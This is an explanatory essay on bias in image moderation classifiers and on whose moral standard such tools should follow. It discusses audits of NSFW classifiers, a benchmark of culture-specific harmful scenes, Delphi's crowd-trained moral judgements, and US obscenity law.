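One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, also tested Microsoft's tool on photos of himself. It gave him a raciness score below 22% when he was bare-chested in long trousers, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when the bra was merely next to him. The tool evidently responds to the bra, whoever is wearing it. Some of the difference in scores between pictures of women and men may therefore come from their clothes, and the test doesn't show how the tool would score a man and a woman dressed alike.

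Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, replied that the company's initial results did not suggest more false positives for women than for men. The Guardian's examples can't refute this, because the journalists chose the photographs and didn't report error rates. Both sides would also need to say whose judgement makes a high score "false". If most people in some group find the women's picture more suggestive, then a higher score for it is correct by that group's standard.

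Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, suspected that straight men had labelled the training pictures, or people from a more conservative culture. That is plausible, but the same gap can arise when every label is right. Suppose a training set contains these pictures:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pornographic | 800 | 200 |
| Harmless | 300 | 700 |

If a program could recognise only the person's sex, it would learn that a picture of a woman has a 73% chance of being pornographic (800 ÷ 1,100) and a picture of a man a 22% chance (200 ÷ 900). Even if no rater judged women more strictly, the people who collected the pictures or the industry that made them would have caused this gap.

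### Flagging ordinary photographs

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured the error rates of three "not safe for work" image classifiers on a much larger scale. They used 11,106 web photographs from the GCC collection and 11,628 everyday scenes from the MSCOCO collection. They treated every image as harmless, so any flag counted as a false positive. Earlier annotators had recorded whether the person in each photograph looked like a woman or a man.

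| Classifier | How it works | GCC: women | GCC: men | MSCOCO: women | MSCOCO: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | An image network trained on pictures sorted into five categories, such as "porn" and "neutral" | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | A frozen CLIP encoder and a small network trained on about 242,000 images from LAION-5B | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | A frozen CLIP encoder and 17 phrases to compare pictures with, no training images | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

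The CLIP-classifier, which LAION supplied with its dataset, flagged women in GCC about 28 times as often as men. Most of the women in the wrongly flagged pictures were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. The classifier flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people.

The researchers also covered parts of pictures at random to see which areas affected the score most. For the CLIP-classifier, these were mainly faces. In one picture, a woman's face affected the score most, although the man beside her was showing much more skin. CLIP-distance had other problems, such as flagging sausages and doughnuts.

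CLIP-distance helps find the source of the bias because nobody labelled images for it. It still flagged women somewhat more often than men in GCC, so CLIP or the choice of phrases can produce a small gender gap without any raters. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification Bias*, likewise conclude that models like CLIP learn to objectify women from web data and pass this bias on to applications built with them.

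But the CLIP-classifier uses the same kind of frozen encoder, and its gap on the same photographs was 17.9 percentage points instead of 1.4, so its additional training probably matters a great deal. This training includes the labels and the selection of images, so the audit can't show whether the gap comes from a strict standard for women or from a shortage of harmless pictures of women. The two classifiers also have different thresholds, which could explain part of the difference.

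Leu and colleagues counted only false positives, partly because downloading explicit images raises ethical problems. A classifier that rarely flags men might also miss many pornographic pictures of men, which this count would not show. The researchers describe GCC's collection method as more lenient than those of the other two datasets, so GCC may contain more borderline pictures, and some people might agree with some of the flags. An audit with named groups of raters would show how many of the flags each group agrees with.

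All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. In GCC, the CLIP-classifier's rates were 8.4% and 1.9%. This evidence is weaker than that on gender, because GCC had only 1,048 photographs of people with darker skin, of which NSFW-CNN flagged one. The researchers also didn't compare skin tones separately for women and men. If more of the lighter-skinned people were women, the gender gap alone could have produced a difference between the skin-tone groups.

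For age, the pattern depends on the classifier:

| Classifier | Children (0–14) | Young people (15–29) | Adults (30–64) | Older people (65+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| CLIP-classifier | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
| CLIP-distance | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes. Bare skin explains some of these errors, but the researchers don't know why the rate for children is so high in two of the classifiers.

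Newer models don't all have the same bias. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) used GCC photographs with the same gender annotations to compare classifiers based on similarity, like CLIP-distance, with vision-language models that also explain their decisions. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. The photographs came from the same collection, so their content alone can't explain why the bias changes direction, and the models must differ too. A company therefore can't assume its own classifier is stricter with women just because LAION's was. The comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from the models' training images, raters or instructions.

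### Violence that the tools don't label

A classifier can also fail a group by allowing content its members consider harmful. In *What counts as harm?*, Tranchese (2026) ran commercial moderation tools on 100 preview images from pornography websites and compared the results with feminist definitions of violence against women. The tools could label weapons and blood as violent, but not strangulation, gagging or restraint.

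This design has the unusual strength of testing the tools against an explicitly stated standard. An operator who shares that standard now knows that these tools won't enforce it. Tranchese goes further, arguing that male-centred standards, sexist training data and biased developers, rather than a technical oversight, have created tools that treat violence and pornography as mutually exclusive.

The results are compatible with this, but also with simpler explanations. A gun has a distinctive shape, while a hand around a neck in a small picture can look like an embrace. A test with matched images could help distinguish between these explanations. If the tools labelled strangulation as violent in stills from crime films but not in similar scenes from pornography, the sexual setting would probably be the reason. If they labelled neither as violent, they might be bad at recognising strangulation.

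### Scenes that are harmful in one region

*CuRSE-Bench* tests whether safety checks miss meanings that only people in some places would notice. It contains 10,709 written requests for pictures that look ordinary in most of the world but have a harmful meaning in one of six regions. One describes a man in a bright green cap posing beside his wife and her colleague. In parts of East Asia, a green cap is a way of mocking a man whose wife is unfaithful. Another 2,648 requests, such as one for a hooded figure pointing a gun at a shop clerk, serve as controls because their harm is obvious anywhere.

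A judge scored each scene from 0 to 10 on how strongly it fitted a given category of harm, such as political or religious harm. The culture-specific scenes averaged 7.74 when the judge had a description of the region's history, norms and taboos, and 6.92 when it had no cultural context. That is a difference of 0.82, compared with only 0.02 for the controls.

All of these scores come from one language model, Qwen3.5-27B, which judged descriptions of the scenes under different instructions. The gap therefore measures how this model responds to context, not how people in East Asia and elsewhere differ.

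There are several reasons to treat its size with caution. The judge without context gave the supposedly ordinary scenes a higher average score than the openly harmful controls (6.92 against 6.65). Its instructions named the category of harm to look for, which may have been enough to make it rate a green cap as suspicious.

The makers had also told the judge with regional knowledge, but not the other judge, to consider coded and symbolic meanings. When they gave both judges this instruction and told the regional judge not to exaggerate, the gap disappeared (−0.10).

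To test whether the hint explained everything, the makers gave the East Asian judge a description of European codes instead of East Asian ones. Its average score for East Asian scenes fell from 7.67 to 7.16, below the 7.45 it gave with no regional description, so the content of the description clearly matters. But the East Asian description raised the score by only 0.22 over no description, compared with a gap of 0.95 for East Asia in the main experiment. The hint may therefore explain a good part of that larger gap.

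Seven of the eight other models also had a clear gap for the East Asian scenes, though context usually raised their scores for the controls as well. GPT-5.5's gap, for example, was 0.58 for culture-specific scenes and 0.25 for controls.

The 10,709 requests are variations on only 1,452 documented harms, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. When the makers treated each request as independent, 42 of the 60 combinations of region and type of harm had a statistically significant gap, but only 23 did when they first averaged the variations on the same harm. The overall gap remained 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.86.

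The tests of deployed moderation tools are harder to interpret. Llama Guard 4 blocked 54.4% of the culture-specific requests and 50.5% of the controls, so it did slightly better on the harms it was expected to miss. The benchmark's makers accept that these totals don't show a weakness on culture-specific harm. They instead cite religious harm, where it blocked only 37% of requests, but the benchmark has no religious controls for comparison.

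They also tested five image generators with a filter for requests and another for finished pictures. On average, 96% of a sample of culture-specific requests passed both filters, but so did about 88% of the controls, such as armed robberies, so the filters are weak in general. Another of their tests used Stable Diffusion's safety checker as the image filter. It works like CLIP-distance and mainly detects sexual content, so it is unlikely to recognise a religious insult.

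Two student researchers for each region, at least one of them a native speaker, assessed every documented harm before it entered the benchmark's collection, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.73. Volunteers from 12 countries, 26 in all, also helped check the finished requests. A request stayed in the benchmark only if at least one native speaker from the region confirmed that it was harmful there.

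These checks are good evidence that somebody in each region recognises the harm, but not that most people there do. Only two volunteers covered South America, one from Brazil and one from Argentina. In some of the South American scenes, pictures of folk saints count as signs of crime, although many law-abiding people venerate these saints. The makers acknowledge that this may reproduce the police's view, and plan to review these scenes. The volunteers also didn't score the scenes as the language models did. A more direct test would have people from several regions rate the same finished pictures, and measure a moderation tool's errors against each region's ratings.

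### What a classifier's documentation should state

Auditors could explain more of the gaps they find if developers published how they made their classifiers. Leu and colleagues could not find out what CLIP-distance's 17 phrases are, how LAION chose the 242,000 images for its classifier, or how many images NSFW-CNN had learned from. A short statement would often be enough. For Q16, it could look like this:

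| Item | Entry for Q16 |
|---|---|
| Raters | 1,812 online workers in the United States and 904 psychology students in Melbourne |
| Question | "This image portrays something …", from 1 (immoral/blameworthy) to 5 (moral/praiseworthy) |
| Aggregation | Average of about 35 ratings: "inappropriate" below 2.5, counterexample above 3.5, images in between left out |
| Pre-trained model | CLIP, version ViT-B/16 |
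| Threshold | Flags an image that is closer to the negative prompt than to the positive one |
| Intended use | Finding images in a dataset for a person to review, not deleting them automatically |
| Date | Ratings published in 2018, classifier in 2022 |
| Errors by group | Not reported |

The entry for raters should list traits that could affect their answers, such as country, age, gender and politics. It should give these only as totals, to protect raters' privacy. The statement should quote the question word for word, along with any guideline. For a policy-conditioned classifier, it should also give the default policy and the source of the training labels, including any models that produced them.

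A statement of the intended use helps settle who is responsible for a decision. Amazon told The Guardian that its tool doesn't determine whether content is appropriate and only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate. A company that deletes every picture labeled "explicit nudity" is using the tool for something its maker disclaims. The statement should also include the threshold, and an operator who changes it should publish the new value, because the error rates in the maker's audit no longer apply.

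Users can tell from a date when the ratings may be outdated, but they also need a version number and continued access for testing. In June 2021, anyone could drag a photograph onto Microsoft's demonstration page and see its score. By July, after the journalists had told the company about their results, a tester needed an account and had to write code.

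## Deciding whose standard should count

Whoever builds a classifier decides whose standard it will follow before recruiting any raters, even if they simply plan to hire the people who are easiest to reach. This decision is easier to debate once people can see how much it affects the labels. Differences between groups of raters can change the labels of disputed pictures, but they hardly affect those of clearly harmless or clearly horrifying ones.

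Schramowski and colleagues found swastikas among the ImageNet pictures that Q16 flagged, some of them in the class "military uniform". Suppose somebody posts a photograph of this kind on a social network. A man at a war re-enactment smiles at the camera, wearing a uniform with a swastika armband. The network shows it to 1,000 users, and 380 call it inappropriate. Twenty of the 1,000 are Jewish, and 14 of those 20 object. What happens to the photograph depends on whose standard counts:

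| Whose standard counts | What happens to the photograph |
|---|---|
| The average of a broad crowd | It stays up, because 62% of users accept it |
| Rules written by an accountable institution | It stays up if the exception for history covers re-enactments |
| Extra weight for the people an image targets | It comes down if the 14 objections count for enough |
| Each user's own choice | It disappears only for users who have blocked Nazi symbols |
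| No automatic verdict, only a flag | It goes to a reviewer, who still needs a standard |

### A broad crowd and the dispute over Delphi

If everyone's opinion counts equally, no single person or company can impose its morals on the rest. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also argue for learning morality from a crowd. They trained Delphi, a language model, on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, and it matched the crowd's labels for new situations 92.8% of the time.

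Their first reason is that general rules clash in real situations. Someone who lies to protect a loved one's feelings breaks the rule against lying but follows the rule against hurting people. Examples can capture such details. Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

Researchers who write rules have to rely on their own values more than researchers who collect examples do. Jiang and colleagues accept that complete neutrality may be impossible, and they state that most of their raters were educated, white Americans.

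Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object that averaging people's answers suits questions with a measurable answer, which moral questions lack. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average was very close to the truth, which anyone could check by weighing the ox. They add that anti-Roma prejudice is a majority view in parts of Europe, so a model trained on the judgments of a crowd there could learn it.

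The preprint on Delphi, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, uses a similar comparison to make the opposite point, that if objective moral truths exist, averaging many judgements might approach them, as averaging many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. This works only if people's errors cancel out. Suppose a jar holds 1,000 marbles, but the glass makes it look 20% fuller to everyone. A million guesses will then average about 1,200. A prejudice that most of the crowd shares skews the average moral judgement in the same way, but nobody can find that error by checking the true answer, as they could by counting the marbles.

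Talat and colleagues also see a political problem, which they call "populism without democracy". People change a society's morals by arguing, as they did over slavery and homosexuality, but a model trained on their past answers gives them no way to contest its judgements. The raters also don't know which new judgements their answers will produce.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* answers an earlier version of this critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics*. The reply compares Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. The comparison is imperfect because the survey reports what share of people in each country hold a view, while Delphi returns phrases such as "It's wrong" without saying who thinks so. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi's makers did warn users, but only after visitors had got it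 to produce racist and sexist judgements. They added a disclaimer to the website within days of its release, and later a form with three boxes to tick.

The preprint has a stronger answer to the charge that contradictory opinions can't yield a consistent morality. Scientists also start from conflicting measurements, then look for a theory that explains most of them and shows where the others went wrong. The philosopher John Rawls proposed something similar for ethics. In 1951 he suggested looking for patterns in people's judgements of particular cases, and in 1971 he added that general principles of justice should in turn correct those judgements. Philosophers call this back-and-forth process "reflective equilibrium". Delphi only learns patterns from judgements, as its makers say, without using principles to correct them, so the answer is a better defence of a possible successor than of Delphi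 itself.

Delphi's developers tested how principles might correct the moral judgments it had learned from crowdworkers. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people into statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of all the statements and 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Some of this disagreement may reflect real conditions rather than prejudice, because the overall rate was only 0.2% when the statements said that people "should have" the right. After further training on about 78,000 questions from users, many of them about gender, race and other identities, disagreement with the original wording fell to 0.7%.

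A crowd's mistakes can therefore be reduced, but the researchers needed a standard from outside the crowd to identify them. Crowd workers also labelled the additional questions, so the researchers corrected the crowd mainly by choosing which questions to ask.

Agreement with people is still the usual test. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the papers mainly check whether models match human judgements.

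### Rules written by an accountable institution

Written rules meet two of the critics' demands, because people can read them and object to them. German law, for example, bans the public display of Nazi symbols but allows it for purposes such as art, research and teaching. If a network had a similar rule and removed the photograph, the man in the uniform could argue that a re-enactment teaches history. Someone would have to answer him, and the answer would help settle the next case. If the network relied on an average of 1,000 opinions instead, he would have no stated reason to argue against.

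It is hard to say who counts as accountable. A government can write rules against pictures of protests, and a company can write rules that suit its advertisers. Users can't vote out a company's managers, and they lose their contacts if they leave a social network.

However, accountability is a matter of degree, and outsiders can check it. They can find out who can overrule the people who set the standard, whether those people must give reasons, and how hard it is for an ordinary person to complain. By these measures, a parliament whose laws can be struck down by courts is more accountable than a company with an independent appeals board, which is more accountable than a company that keeps its rules secret. But accountability to a majority doesn't protect a minority that the majority dislikes.

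### Extra weight for the people an image targets

In a simple vote on the photograph, the Jewish users hardly matter. Even if all 20 had objected, the result would have been 386 to 614. If each of their votes counts w times and everybody else's counts once, the objectors win when

366 + 14w > 614 + 6w

which means that w must be greater than 31. A network that only doubled or tripled the votes of a small group would change almost nothing. To give such a group real influence, it would have to ask the group separately or reserve seats for it on a jury, as the moderators who composed simulated juries could do.

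There are two reasons to give these users more influence. The first is that people who have been insulted all their lives may recognise a coded insult that others miss. They don't need extra votes for this, because they could explain the insult to everyone before the vote. The second is that these users have more at stake. Everybody recognises a swastika, but it threatens some people's safety and merely annoys others. This reason applies even when all voters understand the picture equally well, so it is the better argument for extra votes.

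The main objection is that somebody has to decide whom an image targets. Roma, gay and disabled people were also victims of the Nazis. Believers may feel that a cartoon about their religion targets them, and a politician may say the same about an unflattering picture. If everyone who felt targeted had a veto, little satire or criticism would survive. Members of a group also disagree with each other. Six of the 20 Jewish users didn't mind the photograph, and perhaps some of them want people to see what the uniforms looked like.

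Defenders can reply by limiting the extra weight to images that attack people for traits such as ethnicity or disability, not for their beliefs or actions. This excludes the politician and most religious satire. It is unclear whether it includes the re-enactor, who may not intend to attack anyone. The network would also have to identify its Jewish users, and keeping a list of them would be dangerous.

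### Each user's own choice

If users can choose for themselves, they no longer have to agree, and no majority overrules them. A woman whose grandparents died in a concentration camp can block Nazi symbols while a history teacher allows them. When an image affects only the person who looks at it, it is hard to see why anyone else's opinion should count.

But pictures also affect people who never see them. If a neo-Nazi group uses the photograph to attract members, the woman gains little from having it hidden on her own screen.

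One answer is to let personalised classifiers apply each user's own standard to images that do no serious harm to others, and to apply common rules to the rest. This seems sensible, but somebody still has to decide which images belong in which group. Somebody also has to choose the default setting, which will determine what most people see if few of them change it.

### Flags for human review

Schramowski and colleagues meant Q16's flags for human review. A reviewer can read an image's caption, look up the event and find out whether a man in uniform belongs to a historical society or a neo-Nazi party. She can also explain her decision, and her employer can hold her responsible for it. Talat and colleagues likewise prefer programs that assist people over programs that judge in their place. They compare the assistive programs to seat belts, which protect passengers without understanding ethics.

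At ten seconds per picture, one person could check the 40,501 images that Q16 flagged in ImageNet in about 113 hours, or roughly three working weeks. At the same pace, a network that receives 100 million pictures a day and flags 3% of them would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. Ten seconds is hardly enough time for a reviewer to look up a historical society.

The network could save this effort for disputed pictures and handle the clear ones automatically, but then the program would decide which pictures are clear. Even if people reviewed every flag, they would never see the pictures that the program passed, so its standard would still determine what gets through. Human review improves the evidence for a decision but doesn't settle whose standard should count, because the reviewer who opens the photograph could follow written rules, imagine what the public would say,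 ask the people it might hurt or go by her own feelings.

### Community standards in obscenity law

American courts have faced a version of this problem for decades. The US Constitution does not protect obscenity, so the courts have had to say what is obscene. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the case of a man who had mailed unsolicited brochures for pornographic books, the Supreme Court ruled that a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

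- The average person, applying "contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex.
- The work shows sexual conduct that the applicable state law specifically defines, and does so in a patently offensive way.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The jury in the case had applied California's standards, and the Court saw no need for a national standard. It did not want to force people in Maine or Mississippi to accept what people in Las Vegas or New York tolerate.

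The test combines a crowd's opinion with written rules. Jurors use community standards to decide whether the work appeals to prurient interest and is patently offensive. They judge what the average person would think, much as DIVE's raters had to estimate how harmful others would find a picture. But a jury can't ban whatever its community dislikes, because the legislature must first define the forbidden conduct. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Court overturned the conviction of a cinema manager who had shown *Carnal Knowledge*, a Hollywood film, because nothing in it was patently offensive under the test. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), it held that jurors must judge a work's value as a reasonable person would, because that value doesn't depend on how many local people accept the work.

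This arrangement depends on knowing where a work appears. In the 1990s, a couple in California ran a computer bulletin board with pornographic images. A postal inspector in Memphis, Tennessee, joined and downloaded some, and a jury there convicted the couple by its own community's standards. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Thomas* (1996), noting that the couple knew where their members lived and could have turned away people from stricter places.

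The owner of an ordinary website often can't do that. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court warned that under community standards, anything on the internet could be judged by the community most likely to take offence. How many pictures this would rule out depends on how much the communities' objections overlap. Suppose there are 50 communities, and each objects to 2% of all pictures. If they all object to the same pictures, a publisher who wants to be safe everywhere has to drop 2%. If their objections are independent, the publisher has to drop 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If no two communities object to the same picture, the publisher has to drop everything.

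US courts have not agreed on whose standard should apply online. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a law to protect children online was not invalid merely because it relied on community standards, but the justices gave different reasons. Some thought publishers must accept the standards of every place they reach, while others favoured a national standard for the internet. In 2009 a federal appeals court in the western United States adopted a national standard for obscene emails, but in 2010 another in the south-east declined to adopt one for a website.

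A national standard would spare publishers from having to meet the strictest town's standard, but it would require jurors to know what 300 million people think. It also wouldn't help when a photograph crosses borders. The picture of the re-enactor may be legal in Texas, where he posted it, but illegal in Germany, where someone sees it. A network can hide the picture only in Germany, which is often the best solution for legal rules.

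Moral communities don't follow borders neatly. The photograph might appear in a forum for re-enactors from 40 countries, who have more in common with each other on this subject than with their neighbours. The standard could be that of the person who posted it, the people who see it, the forum's members or the people it might threaten. The law doesn't specify which of these the network should use. Anyone could download a training dataset such as LAION-5B, so even the place where people will see its pictures is unknown.

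### Whether a neutral standard exists

A standard that belonged to no community would make this choice unnecessary. People who study bias in classifiers often reply that no neutral standard exists. This reply can mean at least three things:

- **Disagreement:** people and societies differ deeply about what is right.
- **Relativism:** moral judgements are true or false only relative to the standard of some group.
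- **Embodiment:** every classifier applies some standard.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes the empirical claim that people disagree about morality, which anthropologists and psychologists can investigate, from relativism, which is a claim about moral truth. A relativist might hold that "polygamy is morally wrong" is true relative to one society and false relative to another, but neither true nor false apart from any society. Moral objectivists hold that such judgements are ordinarily true or false for everyone.

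Disagreement doesn't entail relativism. People once disagreed about whether the Earth moves, but whether it moved didn't depend on what they believed. According to the publisher's summary of Tersman's *Moral Disagreement*, critics often use this comparison with science against people who infer from moral disagreement that there is no objective moral truth. Tersman thinks the two cases differ because of when and on what basis we can say that someone holds a moral conviction.

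Relativists therefore need a further premise, and most argue that reason cannot always resolve fundamental moral disagreements, even in principle. *Descriptive relativism* (Wong, 1998) describes a common reply, that societies may share the same basic values but apply them differently because their conditions differ. For example, a society that is often short of food might have stricter rules about waste than a rich one, without caring more about other people. Relativists answer that this explains some disputes but not others, such as whether it is right to eat animals.

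The 2023 dissertation *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* examines the related argument that if objective moral truths existed, we wouldn't find the kind of disagreement we do. The argument has some force, but philosophers also disagree about relativism itself. If lasting disagreement among informed people showed that a question has no objective answer, then whether relativism is true would have no objective answer either.

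Moral disagreement could lead to scepticism, the view that nobody has moral knowledge, instead of relativism. When disagreement led ancient Greek philosophers to doubt objective morality, they more often became sceptics than relativists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

Image ratings are weaker evidence for relativism than moral disputes are, because raters can differ about what a picture shows or how much it upsets them without disagreeing about morality.

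Accepting relativism wouldn't settle which group a developer should follow either. Some relativists think the relevant standard is that of the people judging, and others think it is that of the people being judged. For the photograph, this could mean the viewers or the re-enactors. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most philosophers reject the common view that relativism requires us to tolerate other societies' practices.

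It is much safer to claim that a classifier embodies a standard, because this follows from what a classifier does. It flags some images and passes others, and the pattern of those decisions is a standard, even if nobody has written it down. A program that passes everything applies the standard that nothing is inappropriate. A program that flags images at random avoids favouring any group's opinion only by ignoring all of them.

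Even if moral realism is correct, a classifier's standard still comes from its raters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, realists hold that there are moral truths that don't depend on human practices or thinking. Suppose one of these truths is that nobody should wear a Nazi uniform for fun. A classifier trained on raters who see no harm in it will wrongly pass the photograph. If the raters object, the classifier will flag it, and its standard will be correct on this point but will still have come from them.

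Realists also don't have to believe that every moral question has an objective answer. Enoch points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that realism is only the claim that some objective moral truths exist. A realist can consistently think that torture is wrong everywhere and that rules about nudity are local customs.

Nobody can build a classifier without choosing a standard, but that does not make all standards equally good. A small group's standard can be better than the majority's, as the early opponents of slavery showed. Developers can still make a classifier fairer by hearing more sides, disclosing their choices and correcting obvious prejudice.

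### Images that nearly everyone condemns

Some people hope to avoid most of the dispute by starting from what everyone agrees on. Jiang and colleagues cite research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between people's moral systems, and they see room for optimism about teaching machines what these systems share. For example, the soldiers in the photographs from Abu Ghraib tortured prisoners for amusement, which few people anywhere approve of.

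A shared core like this is useful in practice. If a classifier passes pictures that almost everyone wants to block, it fails by every group's standard, and its operator can't defend it by pointing to cultural differences. Many services could share the labels for such pictures and save their effort for disputed ones. The best example is pictures of child sexual abuse. Spreading them harms the victims again, so people who condemn the abuse have good reason to condemn showing the pictures too.

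For most other pictures, people can agree about the act and still disagree about whether to show the picture. Nearly everybody who saw the Abu Ghraib photographs condemned what the soldiers had done, and many thought that was why the public should see the photographs.

The size of the core also depends on which groups a developer asks. Suppose five groups each condemn 20 out of 100 pictures, and all five condemn the same 12. The core contains those 12 pictures, and up to 40 others are condemned by only one group each. Asking a sixth group can shrink the core but can't enlarge it. A developer who wants a large core could ask fewer groups, or include a picture when 80% of people condemn it instead of 95%.

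People may also agree about cases without agreeing about principles. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* gives the example of a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a deontologist, who believes that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Both will say that killing four people is worse than killing one. But if killing one person is the only way to save four, the utilitarian may accept it and the deontologist will not. Labels from clear cases therefore can't show which principle a classifier should follow in harder cases.

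Even widely accepted principles can be disputed. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's, though many anthropologists have since campaigned for human rights. The makers of Delphi used the Universal Declaration as a minimal standard and admitted that this excludes some opinions, such as those of people who support slavery. Few readers will object to that exclusion, but it is a moral decision, and at some points in history a poll would not have supported it.

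Near-universal agreement can be wrong too. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's 19th-century observation that a belief almost nobody in one age could escape often seems absurd to the next. A century ago, most people in many countries would probably have condemned a photograph of two men kissing. A classifier trained on their labels could have predicted their judgments of new pictures very accurately, and the high agreement among raters would have looked like a sign of quality. Operators therefore need a way for people to challenge labels that hardly anyone disputes today.
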